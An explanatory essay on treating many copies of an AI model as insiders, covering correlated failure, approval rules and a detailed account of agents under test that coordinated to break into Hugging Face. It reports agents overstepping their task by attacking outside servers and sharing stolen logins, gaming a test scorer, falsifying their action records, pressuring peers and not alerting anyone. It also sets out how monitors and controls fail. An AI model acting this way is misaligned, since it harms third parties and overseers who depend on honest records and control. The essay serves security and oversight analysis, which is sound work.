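Asking about a model's means, motive and opportunity treats the model as a single insider. But a company may run a thousand instances of it at once, each with its own task, so an assessor has to decide whether to count them as one insider or a thousand. That decision affects the assessor's estimates of how likely a betrayal is, how much damage it could do, and whether measures designed for human staff would stop it.

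### Counting by weights, memory or credentials

Suppose an insurance company runs 1,000 instances of one model, all with the same weights, divided equally among four departments. The 250 instances in each department share standing instructions and a memory, a store of notes that each of them can read and add to. The instances log in to the company's systems through 20 accounts, each shared by 50 instances from the same department.

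| What the assessor counts | Number of actors | Example of a fault | Instances affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | A secret loyalty from training | 1,000 | Retrain or replace the model |
| Instructions and memory | 4 | A false note in one department's memory | 250 | Correct the memory |
| Credentials | 20 | An account with too much access | 50 | Restrict the account |
| Running instances | 1,000 | One instance misreads its task | 1 | Stop that instance |

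An employee has one brain, one memory and usually one login, so counting employees by any of these gives about the same number. Copies of a model can share weights, a memory or an account, so the number of copies affected depends on what went wrong. If an instance in the claims department leaks a file, the security team might close its account, which stops the 50 instances that use it. If the cause was a false note in the department's memory, 200 more instances are still reading that note. If the cause was in the weights, the remaining 950 instances have the same flaw.

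### When all the copies share a flaw

Suppose each member of a workforce has a 0.1 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the workforce is 1,000 people whose loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one is disloyal is:

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 per cent

Now suppose the workforce is 1,000 copies whose loyalties are perfectly correlated, with a 99.9 per cent chance that all are loyal and a 0.1 per cent chance that all are disloyal.

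Both workforces have an average of one disloyal member, but the risks are very different. The human workforce may well include a traitor or two, but the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million, so an employer can rely on nearly all of a thief's colleagues being honest. The copies would almost always all be loyal, but if one were disloyal, all of its colleagues would be too.

Whether people or copies are safer depends on how many disloyal members it takes to do the harm.

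| What the harm requires | Chance with independent people | Chance with perfectly correlated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 1,000 is disloyal | 63% | 0.1% |
| Two particular members are both disloyal | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| At least ten of the 1,000 are disloyal | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

The copies are much safer if a single traitor could do the damage, for example by leaking a document that everyone can read, but much more dangerous if the company relies on one member to stop another.

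Scott Sagan, who co-wrote the guide to insider threats at nuclear sites, examined a similar problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. One reason is that each new guard might be willing to let thieves in. If any guard could do so alone, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being willing, increasing the number of guards from 10 to 100 raises the chance of at least one willing guard from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Guards may also become lazy because they expect colleagues to catch any problem, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

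If the copies are perfectly correlated, a hundredth guard adds neither a new chance of disloyalty nor an independent check. Sagan's other two concerns still apply. An engineer who knows that five AI reviewers have approved a change may not bother to read it, and a manager may let agents work on more sensitive systems because other agents are watching them.

### Two approvers

Under a two-person rule, if each approver has a chance p of wrongly accepting a harmful request, the chance that both accept it is:

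P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The first term is the chance of two independent failures, and the second is the extra risk from causes they share. You can picture a correlation of 0.5 as the approvers making a single joint judgement half the time and two separate judgements the other half.

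The table uses a 1 per cent failure rate for each approver. The last column adds a third approver, with all three either making one joint judgement or judging separately.

| Correlation (ρ) | Two approvers both fail | Three approvers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 0.100% |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 0.500% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between approvers makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as if they were independent. Adding a third approver then helps very little, because most of the remaining risk comes from judgements the approvers share.

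Copies can still be better approvers than people if they make fewer mistakes. If two tired employees each independently miss 15 per cent of harmful requests, 2.25 per cent will get past both, compared with 1 per cent for two perfectly correlated copies that each miss 1 per cent. A company can estimate the correlation by giving two copies the same harmful test requests and counting how often they miss the same ones. This would measure honest mistakes better than disloyalty, since a disloyal model might behave well in the test.

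### Why copies can still behave differently

Copies of a model may have different instructions, tools and memories, and may have read different documents. Their output also varies by chance. Perfect correlation is therefore an extreme case, and the behaviour of copies with the same weights can be strongly or weakly correlated.

Suppose a model cheats if and only if its task is impossible. Two copies working on the same task will either both cheat or both behave, so the correlation between their cheating is 1. If the copies get tasks at random from a large set, one copy's cheating doesn't help predict the other's, and the correlation is close to 0.

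Two approvers are more like the copies with the same task, because they judge the same request. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the request, both approvers will read them. Giving the approvers different instructions or background information may reduce the correlation, but it cannot remove a flaw that comes from the weights.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR report is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

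OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. From 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. But they all used the same internal service to install software, and some found they could leave messages there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

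By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

#### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' main aim was to pass the test. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

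Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how to fool that check. METR found that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

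METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could be counted under more than one motive. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

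The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A security team looking for hatred of the company or a plan to seize power would have found little evidence of either. But METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

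#### How they worked together

One agent with a large computing budget became an important coordinator. METR estimates that it issued about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it. Other agents took on specialised roles, shared tools and warned each other about failed experiments.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The coordinator had others recruit agents with little computing budget left, and these recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant agents to keep their promises. METR thinks the group achieved things that an agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, even with much more time.

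The agents' coordination was flawed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. At least 19 agents then began using digital signatures to prove who had sent a message, but METR found a case where an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. By 13 July, the group still had not found the general method it wanted for fooling the scorer.

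Agents also passed work to other copies. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the new agent chose a similar name and continued the research. They were separate runs, but the second had much of the first one's knowledge and aims, so stopping only the first would have done little to stop the project.

#### What the participation rate can show

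METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the roughly 700 agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, the attack therefore involved only two sets of weights.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it. This is strong evidence that copies can fail together, but it does not show how much of the agreement came from their shared weights, because the agents were also reading the same messages and encouraging each other. A group of people might also have joined in under those conditions. The distinction matters to a company whose agents cannot communicate, since they might have the same tendencies but could not recruit one another.

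The 90 per cent figure also does not apply to all the agents in the test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But many of the others may never have found the board, so the lower figure does not measure how many would have refused.

The main model was also unusual in that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. When the company reviewed past training, it found that some agents had learned to communicate in improvised ways and that training had reinforced this. Agents allowed to work for longer were also more likely to use the message board.

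The test left out the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the company found that its production instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. If that result is right, the same weights can be much safer in a different setting. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, so independent tests would be more convincing.

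#### The agents that objected

A few agents behaved differently. One judged the activity malicious and avoided it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher and ask for access to a private dataset, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). The agent that proposed it accepted the veto. Copies can therefore sometimes restrain each other, although METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

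None of the agents in METR's records tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. An employer who relied on one copy to report another's misconduct would have received no report. This failure might be easier to correct than a human conspiracy, though, because a developer can train every copy to report misconduct and give it a way to do so. Developers would still need to test whether agents would report under pressure from hundreds of others.

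METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It believes it had access to a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. It also says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

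### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, argues that AI agents combine the hardest features of two familiar security problems. A company such as Facebook has a vast number of users, any of whom might be hostile, but it can give each of them very limited access and use software to enforce the rules. For example, nothing a user types into a post should reveal a stranger's private messages.

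The company's engineers need much broader access to do their jobs. Fixed rules cannot anticipate everything they might do with it, so the company relies on people to review code and approve sensitive actions. This is practical because there are far fewer engineers than users, and because an engineer caught attacking the system can be fired or prosecuted.

| | Users | Human staff | AI agents doing staff work |
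|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Very large | Small | Potentially very large |
| Access | Narrow | Broad | Broad, if they need it for the work |
| Main protection | Automatic limits | Review by colleagues | Too many actions for people to review them all |
| After a failed attack | Can often try again | Usually lose their job | The company can stop or change every copy, if it notices |

Shlegeris is not certain that agents will need such broad access. A company could divide work into small tasks and give each agent only the permissions for its task. This arrangement may suit agents better than people, because agents don't get bored repeating one step a thousand times or resent asking for permission each time. But broad access is often cheaper and more convenient, and waiting for a person to approve each step can cancel out the time that agents save. The company therefore has some choice over how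 much of an insider problem its agents become.

The Hugging Face incident shows how narrow access can also become broad when agents share what they find. One agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board for others to use. If 1,000 agents can each read a different customer's file and message each other, the group can read all 1,000 files. An assessor should therefore consider the agents' combined access as well as each agent's own.

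### Which measures still work

Some assumptions behind the standard measures against human insiders hold more reliably for copies of an AI than for people, while others fail for the copies.

| Measure | Assumption about people | Does it hold for copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Better in some ways, but only for situations like those in the tests |
| Least privilege | Managers know what access each job needs | Yes, if agents have separate credentials and cannot pool their access |
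| Separation of duties | Colleagues will not conspire | Poorly, if the same model fills both roles |
| Monitoring | Misconduct looks unusual, and someone checks | Partly, since records are fuller but there are far more of them |
| Deterrence | People fear the consequences | Mostly not |
| Removal | The organisation can identify and exclude the culprit | Yes, but it may have to remove every copy |

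#### Vetting

A developer can test a model thousands of times, far more often than an employer can interview a recruit, and apply the results to every copy. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, testers might be able to assess a language model in a day. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.1 per cent of the time in situations like those trials.

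That may still be too often for a large workforce of agents. If agents misbehaved in 0.1 per cent of tasks, a company that gave them a million tasks would expect 1,000 cases of misconduct. Real tasks may also differ from the tests. A developer who tested only solvable tasks could have missed the misconduct that impossible ones provoked in ExploitGym. Testing one agent at a time could have missed it too, because much of the misconduct depended on finding other agents. Vetting therefore has to cover groups of agents working under pressure, and a company has to repeat the vetting when it changes the model's tools, instructions or working time.

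#### Least privilege

Software can give an agent access to one file for ten minutes and then withdraw it, which would be tiresome for a human employee. It can also keep the agent from gradually accumulating permissions. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI might persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming it can't do its job without it, so someone still has to judge such requests.

Shared credentials undermine this measure. OpenAI deliberately gave many of its research agents the same login for the internal software service. Agents used that login to build an earlier message board in May, without having to exploit any flaw. A record showing only the login would not have identified which agent was acting. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, before the Hugging Face attack, but agents found another way to communicate. Separate credentials make agents easier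 to trace and limit, but do not by themselves stop them from communicating.

#### Separation of duties

If one copy of an AI writes a change and another approves it, the approval may add little independent judgement. The approver may miss the same errors as the author or accept the same bad reason for breaking a rule. In the Hugging Face incident, copies that were supposed to work separately formed teams and divided up the attack.

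Using a different model as the approver should help if it fails in different circumstances from the model it checks. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack alongside those running on the internal model, so a second model might not object. Both models came from OpenAI. Models from different developers might differ more, though they may have learned from much of the same text. A human approver is more independent but can check far fewer actions, so it makes sense to save human approval for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

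#### Monitoring

A company can record everything an AI agent reads, writes and does, which no employer could do with a person. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' work that included their written reasoning. That reasoning may not fully explain an agent's behaviour, but investigators of a human conspiracy rarely have anything comparable.

Reading all the records is difficult. Many were millions of tokens long, so METR analysed them with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Sol made errors that took the researchers some time to find, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. A company that uses copies of a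 model to monitor each other faces the same danger of correlated failure as one that uses them as approvers.

The agents also tried to deceive the scorer they expected by altering the records of their own actions. At least 96 records, about 7 per cent, contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and the researchers saw no sign that agents had successfully rewritten earlier entries. A company should still keep such records where agents cannot change them.

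Records help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board and get forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal software service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests two days later.

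OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. People make such mistakes with human insiders too, but agents can do more while their managers decide what to do. These agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

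#### Deterrence

An employee who steals may lose a career, a reputation and years of freedom, but an agent has no obvious equivalent to lose. Threatening to shut down an agent may have little effect if its run is about to end anyway. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident agreed to experiments that they expected to end their own chances of success, because the results might help others.

The prospect of failing the test led many of the agents to look for ways to hide their cheating. Human employees may respond to threats the same way. Legal penalties are better aimed at the people and companies that deploy agents, since they can decide how much access to give the agents and how closely to watch them.

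#### Removal and correction

A company with 1,000 employees can dismiss a thief and keep the other 999, but a company that runs 1,000 copies of its only model may have to stop them all if it finds a dangerous flaw in the weights. Stopping them prevents a second incident, but it also stops all their useful work, which gives managers a reason to decide that a warning sign is not serious. A company that has a second model ready, or enough people who can do the work, can act sooner.

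The company also has to find every copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. It also stopped work on models derived from the one responsible. A company would not be able to shut down stolen or openly released copies.

Stopping the agents may not remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents using a different internal OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. Martin and Mercer had thought it less plausible that an AI could keep causing harm after its removal, as a former employee can, but here the material one model left behind helped another cause harm. Removing an agent therefore also means replacing any passwords or keys it obtained and deleting the notes and tools it left for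 others.

The greatest advantage of AI copies over human staff is that a company can correct them all at once. If 1,000 copies have learned a dangerous habit, the developer can retrain the model once, test the result and replace them all, whereas managers would have to retrain 1,000 employees individually, and some would forget or refuse. Mistakes spread just as easily. When OpenAI's training rewarded a few agents for improvised messaging, it changed the weights that every later copy would use.
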